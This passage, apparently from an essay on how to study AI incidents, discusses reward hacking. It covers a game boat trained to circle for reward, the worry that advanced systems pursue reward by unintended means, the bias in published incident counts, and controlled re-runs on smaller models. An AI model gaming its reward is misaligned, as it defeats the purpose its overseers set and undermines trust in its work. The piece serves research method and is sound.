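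Guessing is risky because incidents that look alike can have different causes. Turner's example is a boat that learned to drive in circles in a racing game OpenAI used for an experiment. Training had rewarded the boat for driving in circles, but people often cite it as an early case of what a more advanced system might do to obtain reward. The usual worry about advanced systems is that they will generalise in an unintended way and pursue reward by means that training never reinforced. Calling both "reward hacking" makes the boat look like stronger evidence about those systems than it is.

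Another problem with collections of incidents is that people record and publish the striking ones. Ten reports of sabotage might come from a hundred runs or from ten million, a 100,000-fold difference in rate. Even an accurate rate would show only how often the behaviour occurs under present conditions, not what produces it.

Researchers can identify the cause of a behaviour by changing one part of the training and repeating the run, as the team that trained Qwen3-4B did when it fixed the flaw in the scoring. Repeating the full training of a large commercial model would be very expensive. Investigators can instead use the incident to decide what to vary and run the experiment on a smaller model, but they need evidence that the smaller model learns the behaviour in the same way.
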